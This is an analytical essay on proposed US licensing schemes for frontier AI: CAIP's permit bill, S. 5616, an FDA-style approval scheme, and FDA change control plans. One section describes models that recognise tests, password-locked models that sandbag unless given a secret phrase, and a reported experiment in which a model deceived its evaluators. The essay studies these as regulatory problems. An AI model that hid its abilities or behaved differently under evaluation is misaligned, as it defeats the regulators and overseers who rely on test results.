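| Training | One planned system | Maximum intended capabilities, and why they are safe; a theory predicting how capabilities will develop; a plan to halt if the prediction fails; protection against the model escaping | It adds features missing from the original permit |
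| Model weights | One set of weights | Protection against theft; limits on who gets access; how dangerous the weights are | It wants to hold different weights |
| Deployment | A final version, for a specific set of users | Evidence of alignment; ways to trace, monitor and shut down the system; catastrophic risks | It substantially changes the model or its users |

Three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They could attach conditions such as outside audits, limits on computation or compulsory insurance. The agency would set the scoring rules later, and the score would partly depend on the applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz worried that a developer could spend heavily on a model without knowing what score it needed, and that officials could favour insiders.

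A developer could appeal to a fixed board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards because it gives second chances only to the developer, when the worse mistake is to approve a dangerous model. The bill partly addresses this by letting a second official inside the agency contest decisions that are not cautious enough.

Developers of harmless systems can use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The listed examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. The list classifies systems by use, and Mowshowitz objected that the danger lies in what the underlying model can do. A very capable model remains very capable after a company adapts it to recommend films.

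The agency could not automatically reject a model with openly published weights. It would have to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model. But a developer cannot control published copies, so it would score close to zero on much of the deployment list. In practice, the bill would probably forbid open release of high-concern models, although it appears to leave the question open.

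The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and for longer only with Congress's agreement. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Anyone who defied an emergency order, or who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, would face 10 to 25 years in prison. Improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison. As Mowshowitz pointed out, a developer that expects to be refused therefore has a reason not to apply.

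Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning it would require people to get official approval before speaking or publishing. Mowshowitz replied mainly that Cato says such things about many bills, which doesn't answer the objection. The objection is stronger against a permit to publish model weights than against a permit for a data center.

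Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic of AI regulation, attacked the agency's rulemaking powers. The administrator could skip the usual 60-day wait before a new rule takes effect. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue a similar one as long as a material threshold or consequence changed by at least 20%. Courts could set aside a stricter definition or scoring rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk, or if the administrator had exceeded his authority. Mowshowitz agreed that the 20% clause should go, but defended skipping the wait because Congress could still overturn the rule afterwards.

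These clauses are easy to delete, but the agency's wide discretion is harder to remove, because nobody in 2024 could specify what evidence would show that a frontier model was safe.

### The Romney group's framework and bill

The four senators made a much narrower proposal in their letter to Senate leaders (2024), dated 16 April, which dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, if the models were broadly capable or intended for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity.

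Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and vet their customers. A developer would notify the overseer before starting a training run, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. Only releasing a model would require a licence, and licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model could be released as open source, while the developer of a riskier one might have to limit access to vetted customers.

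The senators suggested that the overseer could be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or an interagency body like the committee that vets foreign investment. They chose Commerce for S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which they introduced with Maggie Hassan on 19 December. The department would have 180 days to open an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, with an authorised budget of $50 million. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

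Within a year of enactment, the under secretary in charge would have to issue safety-testing standards, write the regulations and design an evaluation for developers to use. The evaluation would compare a model's risk with a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. The under secretary could not require tests for anything else. A model's deception of its developer would therefore count only if it increased one of those five risks, whereas CAIP's training permit deals directly with a model that escapes.

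Developers would run the evaluation themselves and send in the findings with a written notice, an arrangement FedScoop described as a "take-home test". The under secretary could then open a review, and would have 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it and five more to report the result. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks, the under secretary could prohibit its release but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review or ask the commerce secretary to reconsider, each limited to 90 days. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could bring ten years in prison, and other breaches could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

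The December bill replaced the April framework's licence with a veto, so a developer may release its model if officials do nothing. The bill also does not clearly require the developer to wait for a decision. The developer must evaluate the model and give notice before release, and may not release a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but no clause bars release during the 90 days. The commerce secretary could perhaps close this gap with a regulation on timelines. Otherwise a company could publish its model's weights the day after sending the notice, and a later prohibition would achieve very little.

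The bill also omits the notice before training and the tiered licence, and it provides little oversight after release. Developers would report on how they follow the testing and cybersecurity standards, but the power to prohibit depends on a review that begins when someone is "seeking to deploy" a model. The office would have no express power to recall a model found to be dangerous after release, and the bill leaves unclear whether an updated version needs a new evaluation.

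Data-centre owners would only have to report each covered facility's location and owner. The bill covers sites with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second and fast links between the machines. At full capacity, such a site would reach the 10^26 threshold in under 12 days. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to follow know-your-customer standards for foreign buyers. They would have to record each buyer's identity, its ultimate owner and where it will use the product, and report any buyer that could threaten national security.

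### How far nuclear licensing transfers

Requiring permission before the hazard exists is the part of reactor licensing that transfers best to AI, since a model can do harm before its release. CAIP's training permit works much like the combined reactor licence, in which tests are agreed in advance. A developer would state the capabilities it expects and halt if the model departed from them. The commitment to halt matters more than the forecast, because AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas a reactor vendor can calculate how its plant will behave.

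Nuclear rules for securing materials only partly suit AI. Inspectors can count reactor fuel, and a theft leaves a gap in the inventory. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Once weights are published, anyone with a copy would need a permit to possess them, and no agency could enforce that requirement. Chips are more like fuel because officials can count and track them. This is a good argument for the hardware duties in both plans, although those duties would do nothing about weights that have already leaked.

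On-site inspection should also work, at least for the largest developers. S. 5616 has no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors. The closest it comes is letting the office devise ways to verify a developer's cybersecurity. An inspector would learn little from walking around a data centre, because the useful records are the training logs and test results, and the people who understand them may work in another city. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, also pointed out that developers might learn to train a frontier model without gathering the chips in one place.

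Reactor designs are a poor match for AI products because a certified reactor design is fixed, whereas a company's AI product may combine several models with scaffolding, the software that connects them to tools. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives this as one reason why statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models. CAIP's bill has this problem because it requires a new training permit for added "features", and Mowshowitz could not tell whether that included tools built around a model without retraining it.

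The largest gap is the lack of an agreed model of how frontier AI fails. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might overheat and estimate the chance of each, partly from the failure records of pumps and valves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that even the overall level of risk from advanced AI is hard to determine, as is each system's share of it. It favoured quantitative risk tiers, but nobody had yet agreed on any. S. 5616 avoids part of the problem by limiting the assessment to whether a model makes five kinds of attack easier than they were without it, which testers can at least try to measure. For accidents in which no person intends harm, a regulator would have little more than the developer's own argument.

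Timing is also a problem. An 18-month review is tolerable for a nuclear plant that will run for decades, but AI developers may release new versions within weeks. CAIP's four permits could take 240 days if a developer applied for them one after another, and a model might be out of date before release. In practice, some of that time would overlap, and a company could reuse its hardware permit. Under S. 5616, a refusal followed by a second review and an appeal could take about 270 days. Most models would presumably pass in the first 90 days, but even that is long for a minor update. Neither plan has an equivalent of the rule that lets reactor operators make small changes and keep a record of them.

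### Why neither plan became law

CAIP's bill had no sponsor in Congress when it came out, although by Green-Lowe's count the group had already held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill. That July the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) cited the short election-year calendar and proposed only cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a robust regime for tracking and licensing frontier models and hardware "would almost certainly require new legislation", though existing laws such as the Defense Production Act might achieve some of its goals.

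S. 5616 expired with that Congress, about two weeks after the senators introduced it, and Romney was retiring. The American Institute of Physics' *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* page lists no action after the bill's introduction. Brad Carson, the president of an advocacy group that backed the bill, called it a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The Senate bill that followed in 2025, from Blumenthal and Hawley, gave testing to the Energy Department and omitted the power to block a release.

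The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (April 2025) presented a successor bill that would keep permits but base them on audits by independent private firms, so the government would no longer have to do all the testing.

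## The academic approval scheme modelled on the FDA

Neither of the 2024 plans from Washington settled what a developer would have to prove before releasing a model. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed attempt to fill that gap. Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, designed a form of approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. People usually call such schemes "an FDA for AI". Salvador borrowed from clinical trials, but he took most of the procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft before the manufacturer may produce and sell it.

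### Permission to train

The scheme would regulate the model itself, not the products that other companies build on it. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration, which Salvador places in the Energy Department, would run the scheme. A developer planning a new model would consult the agency informally and report how much computation it intended to use for the main training run and the later fine-tuning that adapts the model to particular tasks. A project below 10^26 operations would normally need nothing more. The agency could still choose to review a model just under that threshold, or one with an unusual design.

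When Salvador wrote, no known model had crossed that line. The filter depends on the developer's own report, but he thinks a company would struggle to lie about a training run this large because few data centres can handle one and cloud providers could check who their customers are. President Biden's 2023 executive order also already required the owners of large computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so Congress would have to write the reporting duty into the statute.

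A project above the line reaches the first gate, the Training Authorization. The application has five parts:

- a full description of the model, its training data and the planned deployment
- a timeline giving the number of operations for each stage of training
- estimates of what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model), with a tolerance range around each
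- safety measures strong enough for abilities somewhat beyond those the developer expects
- the security of every site that will hold the model, which the agency could rate by the strength of attacker it can keep out

A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency officials would check all this, scrutinizing the estimates most closely. The developer would test each checkpoint during training and would have to revise its forecast if the results fell outside the predicted range. The board could then demand tighter security or stop the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best existing systems only a third of the way through training.

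A forecast that is too high commits the developer to expensive security it does not need, and one that is too low risks a pause, so the developer has a reason to forecast honestly. CAIP's training permit also requires a forecast and a plan to halt, but Salvador's version does more to discourage errors in both directions. Its weakness is that available methods predict a model's average performance much better than they predict a particular new ability. Salvador acknowledges that some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and he would allow wide tolerance ranges for very novel models, where a surprise is most likely.

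### Permission to release

While the model trains, the agency and the developer write two documents together. The agency leads on the certification basis, a list of requirements that would make the model ready for one specified kind of deployment if it met them all. The developer leads on a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each requirement.

Such a list can be as specific as the FAA's aviation rules, one of which requires each emergency light to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The agency also adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Salvador wants AI requirements that officials can test in the same way, such as a low rate of harmful answers on a published test for bias. A model that can browse the web might get a special condition to respect each website's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors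 may read.

After training, the developer would run the experiments, using the techniques that users could apply to the released model to draw out its worst behaviour. Officials could watch some of the experiments, repeat a sample without saying in advance which, and add private tests. They would have full access to the model, including its weights. Where no single test can show that the model meets a requirement, the developer would write a structured argument that it does, drawing on several pieces of evidence, as engineers do for aircraft and railways.

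A developer whose model fails a requirement can offer more evidence, retrain the model and repeat much of the testing, or ask for a narrower release to which the requirement does not apply. If the agency is satisfied, it issues a model deployment card that states who may use the model and under what conditions. Any other deployment is illegal, including use inside the company, a point the Blumenthal and Hawley bill leaves open.

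The certificate would not need regular renewal. The developer and the agency would retest the model periodically, because new software built around an old model can make it more capable. The developer would also report incidents and near misses. Agency inspectors would visit the developer's offices and data centres, and the agency could fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate. A developer that wanted to fine-tune a released model to fix a safety problem would notify the agency, and the model could stay in use while the developer and the agency tested a sample of its behaviour. The FDA uses a more formal method, the predetermined change control plan, for updates to medical devices.

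### The problems Salvador lists

Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) when approval regulation can work. Salvador quotes several of their conditions. The regulator needs a manageable number of firms, honest data, and risks that are well defined and visible in large samples. It also helps if firms expect to seek more approvals. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even profitable ones have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

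Frontier AI meets the conditions about firms fairly well, since few companies can afford the largest training runs and each needs a new model before rivals overtake its last one. It meets the conditions about honest data and well-defined risks poorly. A company also has less incentive to follow the rules if it believes its next model will be so valuable that future approvals will not matter. Salvador accepts that secret use becomes more tempting as very valuable AI gets closer.

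He discusses 13 problems and grades 12 of them by how much they threaten the scheme. Three are "shallow", five are "deep", and four are "blurry", meaning nobody can yet tell how serious they are. He does not grade the last, which is whether another kind of regulation would work better.

Secret deployment is a hard problem for the scheme. A company might get one model approved and then run another, or give its own engineers a copy of a new model the day training ends. Salvador suggests hardware checks and identification numbers for models, but he trusts whistleblowers more, with good reason. Volkswagen put software in 11 million diesel cars that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned of it in 2015 from an employee who defied supervisors. A secretly deployed model would also need staff to run it, who could report it. Salvador would therefore ban contracts that let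 a company take back an employee's shares for criticising its handling of risk.

Writing the list of requirements is probably the hardest problem. Regulators tend to prepare for the worst accident they have already seen, and frontier AI has had few accidents to learn from. Two safeguards that each pass their own test can also fail together. Salvador proposes listing the ways a model could cause harm, asking the public for comments, and starting with broad principles that officials would tighten into exact rules as they gained experience. That order is sensible, but it gives up much of what makes aircraft certification attractive. Broad principles don't allow pass-or-fail tests, so for the first several years the board would rely on judgement, much as a bank examiner does when rating a bank's management.

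The compute threshold also works less well over time. Salvador cites a projection that training a model as capable as those at the threshold, which would have cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. Raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper would keep the regulator's workload down, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. He suggests several tiers of scrutiny and letting the agency adjust the threshold. That flexibility is better than S. 2938's requirement of a joint resolution for every change, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Eventually a regulator would need to sort models by their capabilities, which it can only learn after training.

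Staffing is one of the unresolved problems. Only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government, against roughly 9% of all doctorate holders. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. Fees from companies could pay for a similar staff, as such fees do for about half of the FDA's work on medical products. Salvador's main reassurance is that the agency would review only a few projects a year.

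His list omits the constitutional objection. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI tools are information technologies with some protection under the First Amendment, so a drug-like approval process for them looks like a prior restraint on speech. Duffield made the same complaint about CAIP's bill. The objection would be a bigger problem for Salvador's scheme than for the Romney group's bill, because he wants requirements on bias and misinformation as well as on catastrophic harm. A court would probably be more willing to uphold a rule against helping someone build a weapon than a rule about the opinions a model expresses. The same article recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to concrete threats, none of which would let officials stop a company that declined to take part.

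### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) had already examined the FDA as a model for regulating AI, using a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. The institute, a British research body, drew mainly on the FDA's regulation of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category, rather than its regulation of drugs. It thought general-purpose models were at least as complex as those devices and might pose equally severe risks, and it recommended requiring approval before the models reach the market. It also warned that the FDA mostly judges safety and effectiveness in narrow contexts.

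The FDA judges a drug for a stated use, which a frontier model does not have. The closest medical precedent is gene editing, which also has a wide range of uses. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, gene-editing developers must specify the intended use, and the FDA allows human trials only in a few cases, where other treatments carry higher risks or are much less likely to work. If a regulator applied the intended-use rule to a chatbot, it would have to approve almost every use separately.

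The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the AI industry, concluded that the FDA's approach applies most directly to finished applications, and that applying it to the underlying model presents potentially intractable challenges. A hospital's diagnostic tool, for example, has a stated use and a group of patients to test it on. But as Salvador points out, approving applications doesn't address theft or internal use of the model.

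The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring approval for the model and, in high-risk areas, separate approval for the application. This seems the better approach, because the regulator could reserve trial-style evidence for the applications that suit it. When a medical device includes software that its maker did not write and cannot trace, the FDA already requires the maker to isolate that software from the critical parts of the device or show through testing that it is safe. A company that builds a medical tool on someone else's model is in much the same position.

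Before a drug trial starts, the company and the FDA also agree on an endpoint, the outcome the trial will measure. For a heart stent, it might be the percentage fall in major cardiac events. The endpoint lets the FDA weigh benefit against harm, so it can approve a cancer drug despite terrible side effects. Salvador's scheme tests only safety. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether a chatbot is useful, but they also lose the usual way of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

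Some regulators set a numerical risk limit instead of applying a benefit test. The FAA will not license a commercial space launch if the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast exceeds 0.0001. Salvador accepts that no reliable method exists for calculating such a figure for most frontier model risks. He suggests that officials might instead require developers to keep risk below a level that everyone agrees is unacceptable, and to reduce it further as far as is reasonably practicable. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether a model met that standard.

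The third difference is the trial population. Drug trial results from a few thousand patients can apply to everyone who will take the drug, because human bodies are similar enough. Carpenter and Ezell argued that approval regulation depends on "large samples and well-defined risks", which are not available for AI. A tester can send a model millions of prompts, but the dangerous ones may come from a handful of people trying hard to misuse it, and testers cannot randomly sample the prompts those people will think of.

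Patients in a trial also consent to the risk and mostly bear it themselves. If a model helps one user in a small trial make a pathogen, the victims could be anywhere, so limiting the number of users does not limit the harm the way a Phase 1 trial does. A small trial would still help with ordinary failures such as bad medical advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators consider supervised testing under real-world conditions before approval.

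### The review clock

The FDA's ten-month standard review would be very slow for frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about six times during one review.

Those figures slightly exaggerate the problem. If every leading American developer had to wait, none would lose ground to the others. But customers would wait longer, and the country's lead over foreign developers outside the scheme would shrink. Salvador rates the delay a deep problem because of its effect on that lead, as he believed in 2024 that no lead in the field lasted longer than a year.

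He would save time by having the developer and the agency plan the tests during the months of training, and by letting the developer submit results as they arrive. Each project would have its own schedule, so he does not say how long the final review would take. He also expects reviews to get faster with practice, and notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. That improvement took more than 40 years, and a review of about 11 months would be too slow for a frontier AI regulator even at the start.

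The pace also undermines his reassurance about staffing. He assumed that a developer released a new model generation every one to two years. But the lead changed 17 times in 28 months, which means at least seven leading models a year, not counting strong models that never led. If most of them crossed the threshold, the agency would be running many certifications at once, each with its own board, and would have to review them quickly or let a queue form. A workable scheme would probably give full review only to models with a large jump in ability or a new kind of deployment, and treat the rest as variations on approved models.

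### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested, and its results would then show only how it behaves during testing. Every approval requirement that relies on testing before release has this weakness.

Salvador deals mainly with the case where the developer is responsible for a model hiding its abilities. He cites research showing that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it imitates a weaker one unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, much like Volkswagen's emissions software. His remedies are mostly suited to a dishonest company. Officials could repeat experiments without warning, run tests the developer has never seen, and check that the approved model is the one they watched in training.

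These checks work less well if the model itself is deceptive. An honest developer could run every planned experiment and report the results truthfully, and officials who repeated the tests would get the same reassuring results. Salvador mentions that a model might behave well during training and destructively afterwards, and cites a 2024 experiment in which a model playing a company's assistant deceived its evaluators. He treats this as a reason for more research on testing, but it has a larger consequence for his scheme, because passing a test that the model can recognise may not show that it meets a requirement.

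Testers can make their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, though this gets more difficult as tasks become longer and involve more outside systems. Since the agency would have the model's weights, it could also check the model's internals for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. Neither method gives nearly as much confidence as a large drug trial. A bad result is still good evidence, because a model that helps a tester design a weapon has shown that it can, but a clean result is weaker evidence, and a regulator should give it less weight the more capable the model is. The regulator could therefore limit the first release to vetted users and watch what happens.

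### What carries over from drug approval

The most useful part of the FDA model is the burden of proof. A company must show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, so it has a reason to explain the drug to officials. A former FDA chief counsel told the Ada Lovelace Institute that this gives industry an "interest in educating the FDA about the technology". An AI regulator would need that help even more, because it will know less than the companies for years. The burden of proof also means that inconclusive tests count against the company, whereas under S. 2938 and the Romney group's bill they would favour the developer. One drawback is that a developer may be unable to prove that a harmless model is safe. The regulator would also have to say what evidence was enough.

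The FDA's practice of gathering evidence in stages also transfers to AI, although the stages have to change. Drug trials protect patients by exposing only a few people at first and more at each later step. For a model, a regulator could widen access to its abilities, for instance by allowing internal use first, then vetted customers, then the public. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a good gate comes when a risk can be identified but before it can spread. By that standard, the strictest check should come just before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

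Congress built up the FDA's powers in stages too. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, after its maker had tested it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The law that followed in 1938 required evidence of safety but gave the FDA just 60 days to block a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials to show that drugs work. A time-limited veto like the one in S. 5616 is therefore close to how drug approval began. It would be much worse to wait for a disaster before strengthening the veto for frontier AI, because the first large accident might be far bigger.

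Reporting after release may matter more for AI than for drugs, because pre-release tests are less conclusive. The FDA lets some medical software onto the market with more uncertainty than it would accept for a drug, and then monitors it continuously. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that AI developers, and the companies that build on their models, report incidents and near misses. An ombudsman could take complaints from the public. Developers and the websites that host models would have to restrict or withdraw models that turned out to be harmful.

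A doctor who sees a strange rash can usually ask what the patient has been taking, but the victim of a fraud or cyberattack may not know that the attacker used a model, or which one. A reporting system that relies on complaints would therefore miss many of the most serious cases. Developers can see how customers use models that run on the developers' own computers, and an AI regulator would need access to those usage records as well as to complaints.

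## Approving a model that keeps changing: the FDA's predetermined change control plans

An approval covers the version that officials tested. If the developer retrains the model a week later, connects it to new tools or re-releases it under the same name, the test results describe a version that customers no longer use. Developers already update their models' weights almost every week, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most frontier rules assume that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, its first and largest training run, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined this assumption. If it is wrong, a fairly small round of later training could make a model much more dangerous without coming near a compute threshold.

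The 2024 proposals dealt with updates poorly. CAIP's bill would require a new training permit for added features, and the Romney group's bill leaves open whether an updated model needs a new evaluation. The FDA has a more developed approach, although for much narrower products. A company seeking authorisation for medical software containing AI can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application, listing future modifications and the tests that each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

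### What Congress allowed

The maker of a medical device must ordinarily return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The agency took a median of 162 days to authorise an AI device in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). A model updated weekly would change 23 times in that period.

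A company can avoid the wait by freezing its software, but frozen software loses accuracy as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. European manufacturers often accept that loss because an update can trigger a whole new assessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already accepted. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a company cannot get a deficient device onto the market by promising to fix it later. The agency can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the company to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

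Another clause of section 515C limits drift from one device to the next. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 159 used the 510(k) route, on which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The company must compare its device with the version of the existing one that the FDA originally reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan. Without this clause, a series of small changes could become the baseline for the next product before any official had looked at them.

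Section 515C covers every type of device, as the FDA told manufacturers in a webinar in January 2025. The agency's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* proposes a policy for devices in general, but its final guidance so far covers only devices that use AI.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA published that final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and issued a new edition under the same title in August 2025. In both, the agency recommends that a plan include a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The guidance is not binding, and a company may propose another way to satisfy the law.

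The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. A company might retrain the software on more data of the same kind, make it work with another brand of scanner, or tune it for a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The company also states whether updates install automatically, whether every hospital gets the same version, and how often the software will be updated.

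The modification protocol explains how the company will make and check each change. It has four components.

- **Data.** The company describes how it will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people who train the model.
- **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a set quantity of new data.
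- **Performance tests.** It fixes the measurements, the statistical methods and the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, so that a small loss at every update cannot add up unnoticed.
- **Update procedure.** It explains how it will install the change, revise the label, inform users and monitor the results. The FDA also suggests that companies consider when they would restore an earlier version.

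In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

If a new version fails its tests, the company records the failure and does not install the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The company must usually make a new submission for a significant change that the plan does not list, or for a listed change made by a different method. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

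The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan is. In one, a company retrains ventilator software, a change listed in its plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding what the right answer was). The company needs a new submission. In another, a company sells software that detects misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. It retrains the software on the same images to detect a collapsed lung with equal accuracy, and also needs a new submission.

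An example about intensive care most closely resembles the problem with frontier models. A company retrains a patient monitor to improve its alarms and notices that the software can now predict a crisis. Its change control plan has no method for testing predictions, so the company must go back to the FDA before advertising the new ability.

When a company makes a permitted change, it keeps the evidence in its own records instead of sending it to the FDA. It summarises past changes in its next submission, but the FDA does not intend to review them afresh. This works only if the company's internal controls are sound, so for devices on the strictest approval route, the FDA must reject a plan if the company's manufacturing methods or controls do not meet the agency's quality rules.

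The method is harder to apply to generative AI. The FDA convened outside advisers to discuss generative AI devices in November 2024, but the guidance it issued two weeks later has no separate rules for them. The agency tailored much of the guidance to machine learning, and most plans it had reviewed were for machine learning products. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, and advises companies to clearly limit the range of automatic updates. Its authority also depends on intended use, so a language model that is a medical device when a company sells it to diagnose patients is generally not one when sold as a general assistant.

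### A device example with invented numbers

Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and its predetermined change control plan allows the company to retrain the software twice a year on new photographs from the same cameras.

The company tests each version on 2,000 photographs that its developers have never seen, 500 of diseased eyes and 1,500 of healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it does not flag. A lucky sample can make software look better than it is, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach the pass mark. For a score *p* on *n* photographs, this is about *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

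| Measure | Floor for the lower end | Original version | March update | September update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (lower end) | 87% | 90% (87.4%) | 93% (90.8%) | 95% (93.1%) |
| Specificity (lower end) | 82% | 85% (83.2%) | 86% (84.2%) | 82% (80.1%) |
| Result | | Authorised by the FDA | Pass | Fail |

The March update passes, so the company installs it, revises the label and files the results. The September update catches more disease than any earlier version but raises more false alarms. Its measured specificity equals the floor, and the lower end of the interval falls below the floor, so the company keeps using the March version.

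A doctor might reasonably prefer the September version, since a missed case can leave a patient blind, which is worse than an unnecessary appointment after a false alarm. The company can argue this in a new submission, but it cannot make the trade-off on its own. Even if the September update had passed, the company would need a new submission to sell it as a test for glaucoma too.

### How many devices have a plan

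Few companies used change plans in the first years. Almarie and colleagues found one in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, and 17 of the 28 came from American manufacturers. They suspect that companies were unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. But the FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about how many companies will use plans now.

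The researchers recorded whether a plan existed but did not assess its quality. Other information in the summaries gives some reason to doubt the plans' quality. Only 29.2% of the summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity, which an outsider would need to judge whether an update had made a device better or worse. Almarie and colleagues also cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the American market were advertised as having abilities beyond the uses the FDA had cleared.

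At least one company has retrained its software under a change control plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. The software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the update had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The company used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and compared the new version's results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's. This was possible because the software had one task and doctors could eventually establish the correct diagnosis.

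### A change plan for a frontier model

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full change plan for a frontier model, with permitted changes and pass marks. The FDA's floors stop a product from becoming less accurate, but a frontier regulator would mostly worry about a model becoming better at something dangerous. A frontier plan would therefore need capability ceilings, which are limits on how well a model may do on tests of skills such as hacking or designing pathogens. A plan might contain the rules in this table, whose figures are invented.

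| Change | The developer may proceed if | Fresh review if |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to fix a safety problem | Every ceiling holds and the model refuses dangerous requests at least as often as before | The new training data includes specialist material on weapons or hacking |
| Further training with up to 5% of the original computation | Every ceiling holds after testers have fine-tuned the model to bring out its abilities | The developer exceeds 5%, or a score rises more than 5 points above the approved version |
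| A new tool from an agreed list | Every ceiling holds with the tool connected | The tool is not on the list, or gives the model control of outside systems |
| Wider access | The plan gives no permission | A new class of users gets access, or the developer publishes the weights |

Suppose the regulator's hacking test has 200 sealed tasks, and the upper end of the confidence interval must stay at or below 20%. The approved model solves 20 tasks, or 10%. After a small round of training it solves 26, or 13%, with an upper end of 17.7%, so the developer may release the new version. The developer then adds a tool that lets the model run its own code, without changing the weights. The model now solves 36 tasks, or 18%. The upper end is 23.3%, and the score is eight points above the approved version's, so the developer needs a fresh review before releasing the tool.

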